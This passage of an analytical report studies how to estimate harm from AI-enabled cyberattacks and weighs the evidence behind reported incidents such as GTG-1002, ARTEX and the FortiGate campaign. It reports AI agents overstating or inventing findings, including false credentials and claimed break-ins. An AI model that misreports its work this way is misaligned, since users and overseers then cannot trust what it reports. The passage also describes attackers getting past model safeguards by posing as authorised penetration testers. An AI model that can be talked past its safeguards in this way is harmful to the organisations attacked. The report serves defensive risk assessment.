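This can approach s but never exceed it.

Counting hours can mislead, though. A stage may be short but beyond the attacker's ability, so help with it decides whether the attack happens at all. The time a stage takes also depends on the number of victims. Writing ten thousand personalised emails at ten minutes each would take one person about ten months of full-time work. A model that writes them therefore helps a criminal who attacks in bulk far more than an intruder with a single target.

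### Cost per successful attack

In symbols, Irregular's cost per success is c/p, where c is the cost of an attempt and p its chance of success. For a real attacker, being detected adds to this, because he may lose servers, accounts or tools that he has to replace. If an attempt has a chance q of being detected, and detection costs him L, then

cost per success = (c + qL) / p

In the following invented example, AI makes each attempt cheaper and more likely to succeed, but also easier to notice.

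| Invented figures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt (c) | $2,000 | $500 |
| Chance of success (p) | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of detection (q) | 10% | 40% |
| Cost per success if detection costs nothing | $20,000 | $2,500 |
| Cost per success if detection costs $5,000 | $25,000 | $12,500 |
| Cost per success if detection costs $20,000 | $40,000 | $42,500 |

If being detected costs the attacker nothing, AI cuts the cost of a successful attack to an eighth. If detection costs him $5,000, AI only halves the cost, and at $20,000 it leaves him slightly worse off. If a successful attack on the small company brings in $15,000 and detection costs $5,000, AI makes an otherwise unprofitable attack profitable. Defenders can reverse this by detecting more attempts or by making detection more expensive for the attacker.

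Kassianik, Nelson and Singer calculated the cost per success for several models on Cybench's isolated tasks in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026). With a limit of $0.80 per attempt, the open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1 per cent of the tasks, at $1.03 per solved task. With a limit of $2.10, it solved 86.4 per cent, at $1.45 per solved task. Each additional solved task therefore cost about $4.60.

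GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved task, $0.42, but only because it refused 106 of 117 attempts, and those refusals cost almost nothing. It solved the other 11. Cost per solved task should therefore be read alongside the success rate.

All these dollar figures are probably about three times too high. The paper appears to divide the cost of three attempts at every task by the average number of tasks solved in one round. The totals probably cover all three rounds, because DeepSeek v4 Pro's would far exceed its spending limit if it covered only one. This error would not change how the models compare. The amounts are small even without a correction, and a typical successful run on Zero Energy also cost only a few hundred dollars. For a real attack, the chance of success and the consequences of detection probably matter much more than the model's fees.

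### From test scores to estimates of harm

Cost per success describes one attacker's position. Total harm also depends on how many attackers there are and how much damage they do. Murray and colleagues, a team led by the organisation SaferAI, estimate it as

expected yearly harm = N × A × P × D

N is the number of attackers, A the number of attempts each makes in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D the damage per success. The nine modelled scenarios range from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. One of them, ransomware against a small company, resembles the thirty-employee example.

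They first estimate these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using incident data, case studies and corrections from experts. They get P by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of the attack, given success at the previous one. They then choose tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench and from BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities from programs that pay people to report flaws. For each task, they ask what the factors would be if attackers had a model that could solve it.

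Expert guesses turn a test score into an estimate of harm. Nine security experts, of 43 approached, supplied the guesses for the small-company scenario. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence, then revised these estimates after discussing them with the others. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. A Monte Carlo simulation then drew random values from the estimated ranges many times to produce a range for total harm.

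Small disagreements about the factors compound in such a model. Harm roughly doubles if AI multiplies each of the four factors by 1.2, and rises sixteenfold if it multiplies each by 2. In the small-company scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increase in harm were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'.

Estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios with late-2025 AI, and it rose most for amateur phishing. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests phishing, so the phishing estimate rests almost entirely on judgement. Estimated harm fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead or slow down these attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which removed some of the rare, very costly outcomes and lowered the average, so at least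 part of the fall is an artefact of the method.

### The Bayesian-network proposal

Murray and colleagues organise their estimates as a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows showing which ones influence which. Each possible state of a quantity has a probability, and new evidence about one quantity changes the probabilities of the others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks more widely to judge when the risk from a model becomes intolerable.

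A very small network with invented numbers shows how this works. Experts think there is a 30 per cent chance that a new model writes phishing emails at expert level. A model that can do this passes a certain test 90 per cent of the time, and one that cannot passes 20 per cent of the time. The new model passes. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that it writes at expert level rises to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66%

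Suppose a phishing campaign succeeds 10 per cent of the time with expert-level emails and 4 per cent of the time otherwise. The expected success rate then rises from 5.8 per cent before the test to about 8 per cent after it. A full network would then add the number of campaigns, the losses and finally a risk level such as "high" or "intolerable".

The starting figure of 30 per cent is an expert guess, and the success rates of 10 and 4 per cent might be too. An uplift trial could measure those two rates, which is a good reason to run more trials.

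Jackson and colleagues suggest treating each expert's opinion as a number of observations, with a larger number for more confident experts. An expert who puts the chance of success at 10 per cent, with a weight of 20, counts as 2 successes in 20 attempts. If investigators later record 3 successes in 80 real attempts, the combined estimate is 5 in 100, and the opinion counts for less as more data come in. But confidence may be a poor basis for the weights. Among Murray and colleagues' nine experts, those whose estimates were further from the group's average did not reliably give wider ranges, although the group could have been wrong.

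### Arguments over the risk models

Supporters argue that people already make these guesses without writing them down. A company that says a model gives attackers no "meaningful" help, for example, has made assumptions about attackers, defences and damage. Building a network requires stating these assumptions, so critics can identify the number they dispute and see how much the result depends on it. The network also shows which new test or trial would reduce the uncertainty most. Murray and colleagues add that nuclear power and aviation moved over time from describing risk in words to using numbers.

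Jackson and colleagues also point to shipping and the chemical industry, where analysts have used Bayesian networks to study rare accidents with little data. The comparison is imperfect because criminals, unlike a chemical plant, change their behaviour to get round safety measures. Police and defenders respond in turn, so a network can become outdated even if its numbers were all once right.

The data are a more basic problem, because attackers don't publish their failures, victims often keep quiet, and security companies may exaggerate threats that their products address. Many networks also treat each stage as either a success or a failure, which leaves out partial successes. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the model, so their figures don't measure the effect of safeguards. An estimate in dollars can make the results look more certain than they are,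 and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

These objections are stronger against the totals than against the method. The models are useful for understanding why two experts disagree, but much less useful for predicting next year's losses. Jackson and colleagues propose, among other checks, giving a network only the data from before a known incident and seeing whether it would have predicted what happened.

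## Reported attacks and the evidence behind them

Checking a forecast against a past incident requires knowing what happened in it. When an attack involves AI, investigators often know that an agent was at work but not what it achieved, or that somebody stole data but not how. Until early 2024, the public evidence was mostly criminals' advertisements, such as the one for WormGPT, and disclosures by Microsoft and OpenAI about users who wanted help with office work. Since 2025, several companies have described attacks in which agents ran commands on victims' networks. How much of the attacks these companies could observe varied widely.

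### Where the evidence comes from

If an agent breaks into the thirty-employee company, the intruder's computer sends prompts to a model provider and commands to the company's web server. The attack can therefore leave traces with the provider, on the intruder's computer and at the company. It may also leave traces on a decoy if the agent has tried to break into one.

The provider has a record of the conversation between the model and its scaffold, including the output of every command, so it can often follow an intrusion step by step and see how often a person stepped in. This record is good evidence of how autonomously the model acted, but weaker evidence that the attack succeeded, since the provider sees the victim's network only through the command output and the model's comments on it. Account details may help identify the user, but they can be false. Users also disguise what they are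 doing. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes attackers who worded their requests neutrally to avoid refusals, and one who claimed to be testing the defences of his home network. Outsiders can't normally check these records.

Attackers' own servers can provide more evidence, because they may hold the operator's instructions as well as the agent's work. In autumn 2026, the security company CrowdStrike traced attacks on South Korean financial firms to one internet address. Files there led to a second server, which also had open folders, containing agents' session histories, settings and notes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*. One prompt included a username and a place in China, which CrowdStrike thinks are probably the attacker's. It has only moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted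 money.

Some of the logged sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, with models from other companies, so the name "Claude Code" in a file doesn't prove that a Claude model did the work. Anthropic may have no record of those sessions. Investigators usually find such files because an attacker forgot to protect them, so the published cases probably overrepresent careless attackers. The folders in the South Korean case had been open since mid-August, about seven weeks before CrowdStrike reported on them, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*.

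Decoys, often called honeypots, are systems that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Amazon runs tens of thousands of them in a network called MadPot, which records nearly two billion hostile interactions a day. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) gives an example of what Amazon can learn from one. The decoy offered unfamiliar tools, including one that appeared to supply login details for cloud services. A visitor used the right tool within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions and tested the fake login details within ten seconds. It took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, about one every eight seconds, without a syntax error. Its longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when it changed its approach.

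Amazon's cloud business, AWS, concluded with moderate confidence that the visitor was an autonomous agent. It reasoned that a person would have needed hours to understand the tools and would probably have mistyped something, while a fixed script could not have used tools it wasn't written for. Moderate confidence seems right, because a third of a second is very quick for a large language model, and someone could write a script that looks for tools with promising names. But a script would less easily explain why the visitor changed its approach, trying five ways of removing the data. The data were fake, so the episode is not evidence of harm.

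The same study also found that attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026). A person or an ordinary script could have carried out any of these attacks on AI systems, so the rise doesn't measure attackers' use of AI.

Victims' machines and logs are usually the best evidence of what an intruder reached, but they often reveal little about whether the intruder used AI. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, which the security company Kaspersky investigated. The AI model ran on the attackers' server, and the program on the victim's machine carried out the commands it received, so an investigator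 with access only to that machine would have found no AI on it.

The pace of commands can suggest that an AI agent, rather than a person, is carrying out an attack. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told the news site CyberScoop that a person at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, whereas an agent could exceed 1,500. Ordinary scripts can be even faster, so other evidence is also needed, such as a change of method after an unexpected result. Forensic records may also have gaps. The security company Arctic Wolf studied several intrusions involving an AI tool called AntiFox but could not work out how the attackers first got into the web servers, according to TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers*.

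Occasionally, a malicious program's code proves that AI was involved. Google found one such program, PROMPTFLUX, with a built-in function for requesting new code from Google's Gemini model to evade antivirus software. The program was unfinished, and Google judged that it had not shown an ability to compromise a victim's device or network.

### Anthropic's espionage case

The evidence for the best-known case comes from an AI provider's records. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The operators had claimed to be employees of a security company doing authorised tests.

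In Anthropic's account, as summarised by Kaspersky's industrial security team (Kaspersky ICS CERT, 2026), attackers used AI at every stage, from choosing targets and getting in to exploring the network. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, with people intervening at perhaps four to six important decision points in each campaign. It based the estimate partly on the pace and volume of requests, but did not publish the underlying data.

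Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 per cent is hard to interpret because the agent's share of the work depends on how work is measured. Suppose a person chooses the target, approves the first break-in and decides which data to take, while the agent runs 997 commands in between. The agent did 99.7 per cent of the work by number of actions, but the person made the three most important decisions. The agent's share would be different again if work were measured in hours of skilled labour saved. The figure is good evidence that people didn't type most of the commands, but it doesn't mean that the attack would have gone 80 to 90 per cent as well without human involvement.

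Only a small number of the roughly 30 attacks succeeded, and Anthropic did not name the victims. It reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. Claude's reports included login details that didn't work and publicly available information presented as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This makes provider records harder to use as evidence, because a model's message that it has broken in may be false.

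Several security researchers thought Anthropic had published too little to support such a large claim. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, was among those who criticised the lack of indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints. Other organisations use them to search their own logs for the same attacker. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, doubted that attackers could get such good results from a model when other users kept getting refusals and errors. Anthropic also corrected its public summary, which first said the agent made thousands of requests per second. The corrected version says it made thousands of requests, often several per second.

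Anthropic gave outsiders no addresses to search for, and its reasons for withholding some other details do not explain this. Victims may not want publicity, and attackers who rely on common open-source tools leave few distinctive files. Anthropic also sells the model involved, so it has an interest in how powerful the model appears, although reports of misuse also reflect badly on the company.

The objection weakens some of Anthropic's claims more than others. A provider is unlikely to be wrong about whether its own model produced a set of commands, so the use of AI is well supported. Anthropic's estimate of the model's share of the work and its count of successful break-ins have much less public support. Other organisations repeated the claims, but this added no support. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes several independent cases in which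 commercial models carried out attack work over long campaigns. These cases make Anthropic's account more plausible and are a fairly good answer to Tentler's general doubt, but they can't confirm what happened to the 30 targets.

An earlier Anthropic report, from August 2025, describes a criminal who stole data and demanded money for not releasing it. The criminal used Claude Code to help explore networks, collect login details and break in. The published evidence again came from the provider. Because every extortion victim receives a demand, the victims could have confirmed the attacks independently, but no one named them. Anthropic wrote that the operation had "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations in a month. Carrier Management (2026) later dropped that qualification, writing that it had "impacted" at least 17.

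### A low-skilled attacker with 600 devices

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used several commercial AI services. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which organisations use to protect their networks, in over 55 countries. Amazon's evidence included files the attacker had left on a publicly accessible server.

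Security Boulevard's *Attacker Breached 600 FortiGate Appliances in AI-Assisted Campaign* (2026) reports that the attacker used a simple method to breach this large number of devices, finding login pages that were open to the internet and protected only by weak passwords. Amazon saw no exploitation of flaws in the devices. Carrier Management adds that the attacker moved on when defences were stronger and, once inside a network, largely failed at anything beyond the most straightforward attacks.

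Amazon concludes that AI helped an unskilled person work on a large scale. That is plausible, but automatic password guessing is much older than language models, and nobody can rerun the campaign without AI to measure the difference. The failures are also informative because the attacker had several AI services and a strong incentive to get further.

### ARTEX

A developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX, an agent scaffold for penetration testing, on GitHub in July 2026. The operator states a goal in ordinary language, a planning agent divides it into tasks, and other agents carry them out and record their findings in a shared store. ARTEX works with models from many providers.

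An attacker can switch providers or use several at once, which makes the evidence harder to assemble. According to the FBI, attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* reports that these models were cheap and capable, and showed no noticeable safeguards when the user described the work as penetration testing. Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX on 8 October after reports of misuse, saying it was meant for authorised tests. Copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remain available.

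Five publications within six weeks describe its misuse.

| Publication | Main evidence | Main finding | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 7 October | Files on attackers' servers | Data stolen from South Korean financial firms | Number of victims |
| Microsoft, 21 October | Sign-in records and activity in customers' accounts | Attempts on more than 2,250 customer accounts; high-level access at "many" organisations | How many attempts succeeded |
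| CrowdStrike, 29 October | Recovered instructions and activity on victims' networks | Over 200 organisations attacked in 11 days | How many break-ins beyond nine |
| Amazon, 13 November | Agents' notes captured by decoys | Large-scale theft of access keys for AI services | Whether the agents' claims were true |
| FBI, 13 November | Earlier reports | Misuse by various attackers since at least August | No new incidents described |

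Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* notes that the FBI's alert, which seems to confirm the rest, only summarises 11 earlier reports. When the FBI and Microsoft describe the same attack, both accounts may therefore come from Microsoft. The alert is still useful because it collects technical traces and advice in one place, and the FBI was willing to publish them under its own name.

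The date of the warning caused confusion because the FBI issued the alert on 13 November and publicised it again the following week, when the United States was having a run of unrelated computer problems, including bank outages and grounded flights. TRT Haber's *FBI* reports that an FBI official saw no apparent link between ARTEX and those problems, and that the bureau stressed the alert was not new.

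### 2,250 sign-in attempts

ConnectWise makes software for companies that run other companies' computer systems. One of its products backs up customers' Microsoft 365 data, so it had standing permission to enter their accounts, which Microsoft calls tenants. In October 2026, attackers stole the product's login details and used them to try to get into those tenants. Each tenant belongs to an organisation, so the thirty-employee company would have one.

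The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* quoted Microsoft as saying that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX "to attempt to sign-in to more than 2,250 tenants". CyberScoop quoted Microsoft as saying that the group used ARTEX "to reach" the tenants. The headline of Infobae's *Hackers vinculados a China usaron un sistema de IA* (2026) reported the attempts as breaches of more than 2,250 companies.

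Accounts of the FBI alert differed in the same way. Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) quotes the bureau's phrase "attempted authentication", while Infosecurity Magazine says the attack enabled access to more than 2,250 tenants. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* explicitly distinguishes attempted authentication from actual access.

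According to Infobae, the security company Huntress separately identified activity involving almost 1,000 tenants and confirmed unauthorised entry to 162 of them, or about 16 per cent. The same share of all 2,250 tenants would be about 365, but the tenants Huntress could examine may not be typical, so 162 is better treated as a minimum than as the basis for an estimate.

Microsoft cautioned that a successful sign-in does not necessarily mean that the intruder viewed or copied customer data. However, it found that the attackers had changed login details and privileged roles in several customers' accounts, which could let them return later. Most of the group's attempts failed, but Microsoft says the attackers gained lasting high-level access at many organisations, in some cases less than three hours after first targeting them.

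A second figure, 2,900 attempts per minute, also needs careful interpretation. Microsoft gives that rate for the sign-ins to the 2,250 tenants, but the same number also appears as the peak rate of a separate password-guessing campaign between 10 and 14 October. That campaign produced over 151,000 failed sign-ins against 327 accounts at eight organisations, an average of about 21 a minute over the five days. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* reports that Microsoft observed no successful sign-ins from the campaign. A simple program can guess passwords at 2,900 attempts per minute, so the rate is little evidence of what the language model contributed.

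### 1,600 exposed consoles

An ARTEX console is the web page from which an operator controls the agents. The FBI cited researchers who had found more than 1,600 of them exposed on the internet by early November. Censys, a company that scans the internet, published a count of 1,465. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*, about 650 of those were in two blocks of identically configured machines, which could well belong to very few operators. The other 815 or so looked distinct.

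Nobody knows how many of the 815 belonged to criminals. ARTEX is a penetration-testing tool, and researchers, students and security companies had good reasons to install it after it became notorious. Censys found other tools that it classes as threats on 155 of the 1,465 machines (10.6 per cent), but some of those tools also have legitimate uses, including an asset-scanning program by the developer of ARTEX. TechRadar nevertheless described around 1,500 "malicious instances".

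The count may also be too low, because a careful attacker would keep the console off the public internet. Arete's *Threat actor leverages AI to breach FortiGate devices* gives a much higher figure, about 4,100 internet addresses "potentially" hosting ARTEX. Arete may have used a looser test, or counted later, when there were more copies. None of the three totals is an estimate of the number of attackers.

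### Nine victims or 140

CrowdStrike's second case concerns Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group it has tracked since 2021. Beginning on 17 October, the group used one ARTEX controller against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. CrowdStrike confirmed activity after the break-in at nine of them, where the group had installed a backdoor.

The company also told CyberScoop that about 140 targets had been compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). This figure includes both confirmed cases and those where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that an intrusion had succeeded. Both figures are defensible, though one is nearly 16 times the other. News reports that say Vapor Panda "breached" 140 organisations omit the uncertainty, but many real victims may be missing from reports that mention only nine.

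Meyers later told South Korean reporters that some attacks on organisations there had succeeded, but he did not name the victims or say how much the attackers had taken, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. CrowdStrike improved on Anthropic's espionage report by publishing indicators of compromise, which other organisations could use to look for traces of the same campaign.

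CrowdStrike also counted about 45 attacks by agents in September and 126 in part of October. Some of the rise is probably real, since ARTEX had only recently appeared. But investigators also learned to recognise ARTEX's traces that autumn, so they may now identify attacks that they would earlier have attributed to a person.

### What the agents wrote about themselves

Amazon's evidence about ARTEX comes from its decoys, some of which imitated services that give access to language models. CJ Moses, who leads security at Amazon, writes that the decoys captured requests from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November. When the agents tried to use a decoy as their model service, they sent it their notes from attacks elsewhere.

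The notes described a campaign to steal the access keys that organisations use to pay for AI models. The agents tested each key and added working ones to a shared pool, which paid for the search for more keys. They worked through countries in a fixed order and listed hundreds of targets. The operators had told the agents to leave out mainland China and government websites.

The plans and reports are detailed, but an agent wrote the reports. Amazon could not verify the agents' claims about what they did on systems it could not see, and it warned that the attackers had not necessarily breached every target. Check Point's researchers examined ARTEX control panels and found that agents ran large attacks for a few hundred dollars with little human input. They also found that the agents still failed and reported successes that had not happened, as Claude had for GTG-1002.

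An agent's note that a key works is easier to believe than a note that it has copied an important database. The agent can check a key by using it, so a note that the key works has probably passed some kind of test, but a note about a copied database may mean only that the agent sent the request. In a separate ARTEX-related incident, investigators at the internet company Cloudflare saw about 400 requests for copies of databases within an hour but did not confirm that any had delivered data, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*.

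Amazon believes with moderate confidence that the campaigns came from several groups linked to China. It cites simplified Chinese in the prompts, Chinese time-zone settings, and the choice of targets and tools. These clues support one another, but they would all also fit ordinary Chinese-speaking criminals. The use of ARTEX is the weakest clue because anyone could download it.

### The operator's part

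Amazon's notes came from agents that apparently worked for long periods on standing orders. In the Vapor Panda case, the operator was much more active. Recovered transcripts include Chinese messages labelled "human instruction", with directions on which passwords to extract and which security software to look for. To attack a Greek government body, the operator gave the agents a file taken from its mail server in 2022. The agents used keys from the file to read mailboxes, then combined what they found with another old leak to get into the internal network.

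A log of that attack might show agents issuing nearly all the commands, but the agents depended on stolen material that a person had kept for years and knew how to use. An attacker without such an archive could have run the same software and failed.

The attackers in the Kaspersky case divided the work between people and AI differently. They broke in by hand, spent about a day exploring the network, then did nothing for two weeks. The agent they installed afterwards surveyed its first machine within two minutes and mapped the network in about five hours. Several days later, the agent moved between machines, collected login details and exported a database in less than an hour. The attackers controlled the network's chief administrator accounts within three to four days of installing the agent.

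Here people did the first stage and the agent did the middle and later ones. Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group said there was still no evidence of hacking with no human involved, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. That is a demanding standard, because a person who sets a goal and leaves the agent alone for a day is still involved, even though the victim would hardly notice any difference from a fully autonomous attack.

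### Grading the cases

The South Korean bank case has the best combination of evidence, because CrowdStrike had the attacker's files and the victims reported their own losses. Shinhan Bank and Yegaram Savings Bank said that breaches had affected 25,000 and 40,000 people. The country's financial regulator issued a warning the day before CrowdStrike published. The FBI's total is about 67,000 people, close to the banks' combined 65,000.

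In a different South Korean case, police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations and the theft of about 8.2 million records. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* says the suspects mostly used ARTEX. These are still allegations, but the case may eventually provide the best evidence of who did what, because police can seize computers and question suspects.

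In the table below, evidence of AI use is "strong" if investigators had direct records of a model or agent at work. Autonomy is "high" if the agent appears to have chosen its own steps for long periods, and "medium" if a person regularly directed it or carried out a whole stage of the attack. Evidence of harm is "strong" if a victim has acknowledged the harm or several investigators have found it. The last column separates confirmation of the break-in from confirmation that AI was used, because victims usually confirm only the break-in. In the ConnectWise case, for example, Huntress and ConnectWise both found unauthorised access, but ConnectWise relied partly on Microsoft to identify the attacker. The table leaves out the test runs that reached real organisations, since no attacker directed them.

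| Case | AI use shown | Autonomy shown | Harm confirmed | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Strong | None in an attack | None | None cited |
| Data extortion, August 2025 | Strong | Medium | Weak: 17 organisations "potentially" affected | None public |
| GTG-1002 | Strong | Medium to high, but method unpublished | Weak: a few unnamed victims | None public |
| FortiGate devices | Strong | Low to medium | Medium: over 600 devices | None cited |
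| South Korean banks | Strong | Medium | Strong: about 65,000 people at two banks | Break-ins yes; AI use no |
| ConnectWise customers | Medium: Microsoft's assessment | Medium | Strong for entry, unclear for data theft | Break-ins yes; AI use no |
| Vapor Panda | Strong | Medium | Medium: 9 firm cases, about 140 in all | None cited |
| Theft of AI access keys | Strong, though only moderate confidence that it was ARTEX | High | Weak: agents' own claims | None for these victims |
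| Educational institutions | Strong | Medium: people broke in first | Medium: administrator accounts and a database | None cited |
| Visitor to Amazon's decoy | Medium | High, with moderate confidence | None possible | None |
| South Korean arrests | Medium: police account | Not shown | Medium: 8.2 million records alleged | No court finding reported |

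## How incidents and test results are weighed against each other

The strongest test results and the best-documented attacks mostly come from different models. OpenAI's Astra models took over a well-protected simulated network in every completed run, but none of the criminal or espionage cases in the previous section is known to have involved them. People who misused ARTEX mostly chose cheap Chinese models, which score lower in tests, but some of these users did serious damage. Forecasts of attacks based on test scores have to account for both facts.

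### High scores without matching attacks

In late 2025, Irregular asked why models that did so well on isolated tasks had not brought a wave of large, fully automated break-ins. It answered that agents wrote good individual commands but could not sustain a plan across a whole network. That explanation fits the end of 2026 less well, because the Astra models sustained a coherent attack on Zero Energy for many hours.

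Several other explanations are possible, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Attackers can't get the best models | Attacks of the tested kind begin soon after a comparable open-weight model appears |
| Safeguards stop them | Providers' records show many capable users giving up after refusals or bans |
| Attackers don't need better methods | Criminals who have a strong, unrestricted model go on using older methods |
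| Investigators don't notice the AI | Seized computers reveal agents behind attacks previously attributed to people |
| The tests are too easy | The same model fails on the same network once defenders are watching |

The evidence on safeguards is mixed. IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) describes a case, investigated by the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which a Chinese-speaking attacker, apparently working alone, used an AI agent against 460 targets, mostly in China and neighbouring countries. According to Forkast, the attacker tried several tools, including Claude Code, and chose DeepSeek because Anthropic's and OpenAI's controls blocked the work. The safeguards changed which model the attacker used but didn't prevent the campaign.

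Talos, Cisco's security research group, found that safeguards gave little protection, since most of the attackers it studied persuaded their models to help. But Talos worked from files that attackers had left behind, and anyone who gave up after a few refusals would leave little to find. Its sample therefore probably overrepresents attackers who got past the safeguards.

There is better evidence that older methods still work. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, spent over 500,000 hours investigating intrusions in 2025. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures. This doesn't rule out unnoticed AI use, because an AI agent that logs in with a stolen password can leave the same trace as a person.

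All five explanations could be partly true. Testers can check the last one by adding defenders to a range, but checking the others requires records held by providers, police and victims.

### Serious attacks with cheaper models

Some of the damage done with cheaper models is probably due to weak targets. The FBI found ARTEX particularly effective against systems that get less attention than an organisation's main products, such as supplier portals, staff tools and old services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. The FBI also said ARTEX produces noisy traffic that may set off alarms, but works so fast that defenders have little time to react. Such an agent would score low on a test that penalised noise, even though noise does little to hinder an attack on a system nobody is monitoring.

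Scale is another explanation. CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine of the roughly 200 organisations that Vapor Panda attacked, or about 4.5 per cent. An agent with that success rate would have about a 63 per cent chance (0.955¹⁰) of failing all ten runs in a typical cyber range test, but it would still be expected to get into nine of 200 organisations. However, CrowdStrike's broader count of about 140 would mean a success rate of roughly 70 per cent, which would point to weak targets or skilled operators rather than scale.

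Low prices make attacks on this scale affordable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. At list prices, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

CISA's experience also supports the explanation based on scale. In an alert on 30 November 2026, it said that agent frameworks like ARTEX let attackers target more organisations, faster and by more routes, but do not change their methods or the flaws they exploit. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that the agency had responded to "numerous" incidents, but gives no figure.

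It is less clear how much the operator contributes. Talos found that an attacker's existing skill had a large effect, with novices achieving little and experts building impressive tools. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 and concluded that orchestration, meaning how users organise the AI's work, now separates high-risk from low-risk users, rather than technical skill. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because setting up a team of agents and noticing when they go wrong also takes skill. Neither sample includes people who avoided detection.

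To separate these explanations, researchers could copy some of the networks that ARTEX users attacked and run the same scaffold on them with a cheap model and a strong one. They would test each model with and without the operator's messages and stolen files. If both models got in without help, the targets were weak. If both needed the operator's material, the person mattered more than the model. The researchers would also need to include networks where the attackers had failed, or they would be testing only the easy ones.

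### How far one report should move belief

Bayes' rule shows how much a single report of an AI-run attack should change somebody's mind. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report if true) / P(report if false)

Suppose a reader is judging the claim that criminals have agents that can carry out most of an intrusion into an ordinary company without human help. She thinks the claim has a 20 per cent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. (All numbers here are invented.) She picks one security company in advance and waits for its annual report. If the claim is true, there is a 30 per cent chance that the company will describe such an attack. If the claim is false, the chance is 5 per cent, because the company might mistake a script for an agent, believe an agent's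 false success message or overlook what a person did.

The company does describe an attack. Because 30 per cent is six times 5 per cent, the odds rise from 1:4 to 6:4, and the reader's belief rises from 20 to 60 per cent.

Most people don't choose a company in advance, however. They hear about an attack because one of many companies published something striking. If twenty companies are looking, each with the same chances as before and independent of the others, at least one is almost certain to describe an AI-run attack if the claim is true, but there is still a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that one will if the claim is false. Learning only that some company has reported an attack should therefore raise the reader's belief in the claim from 20 to about 28 per cent.

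She would learn more by finding out what the other nineteen companies saw. If the claim were true, about six of the twenty should have reported an attack, compared with one if it were false. If the other nineteen had looked and found nothing, that would be strong evidence against the claim. In practice the evidence would be weaker, because real companies have different customers and don't all look equally hard.

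A second report helps only if it rests on separate evidence. Independent reports from two of the companies picked in advance would raise the reader's belief to 90 per cent, but belief would stay at 60 per cent if the second company had only repeated the first one's findings. The FBI's summary of earlier reports on ARTEX should therefore add much less than a new investigation would.

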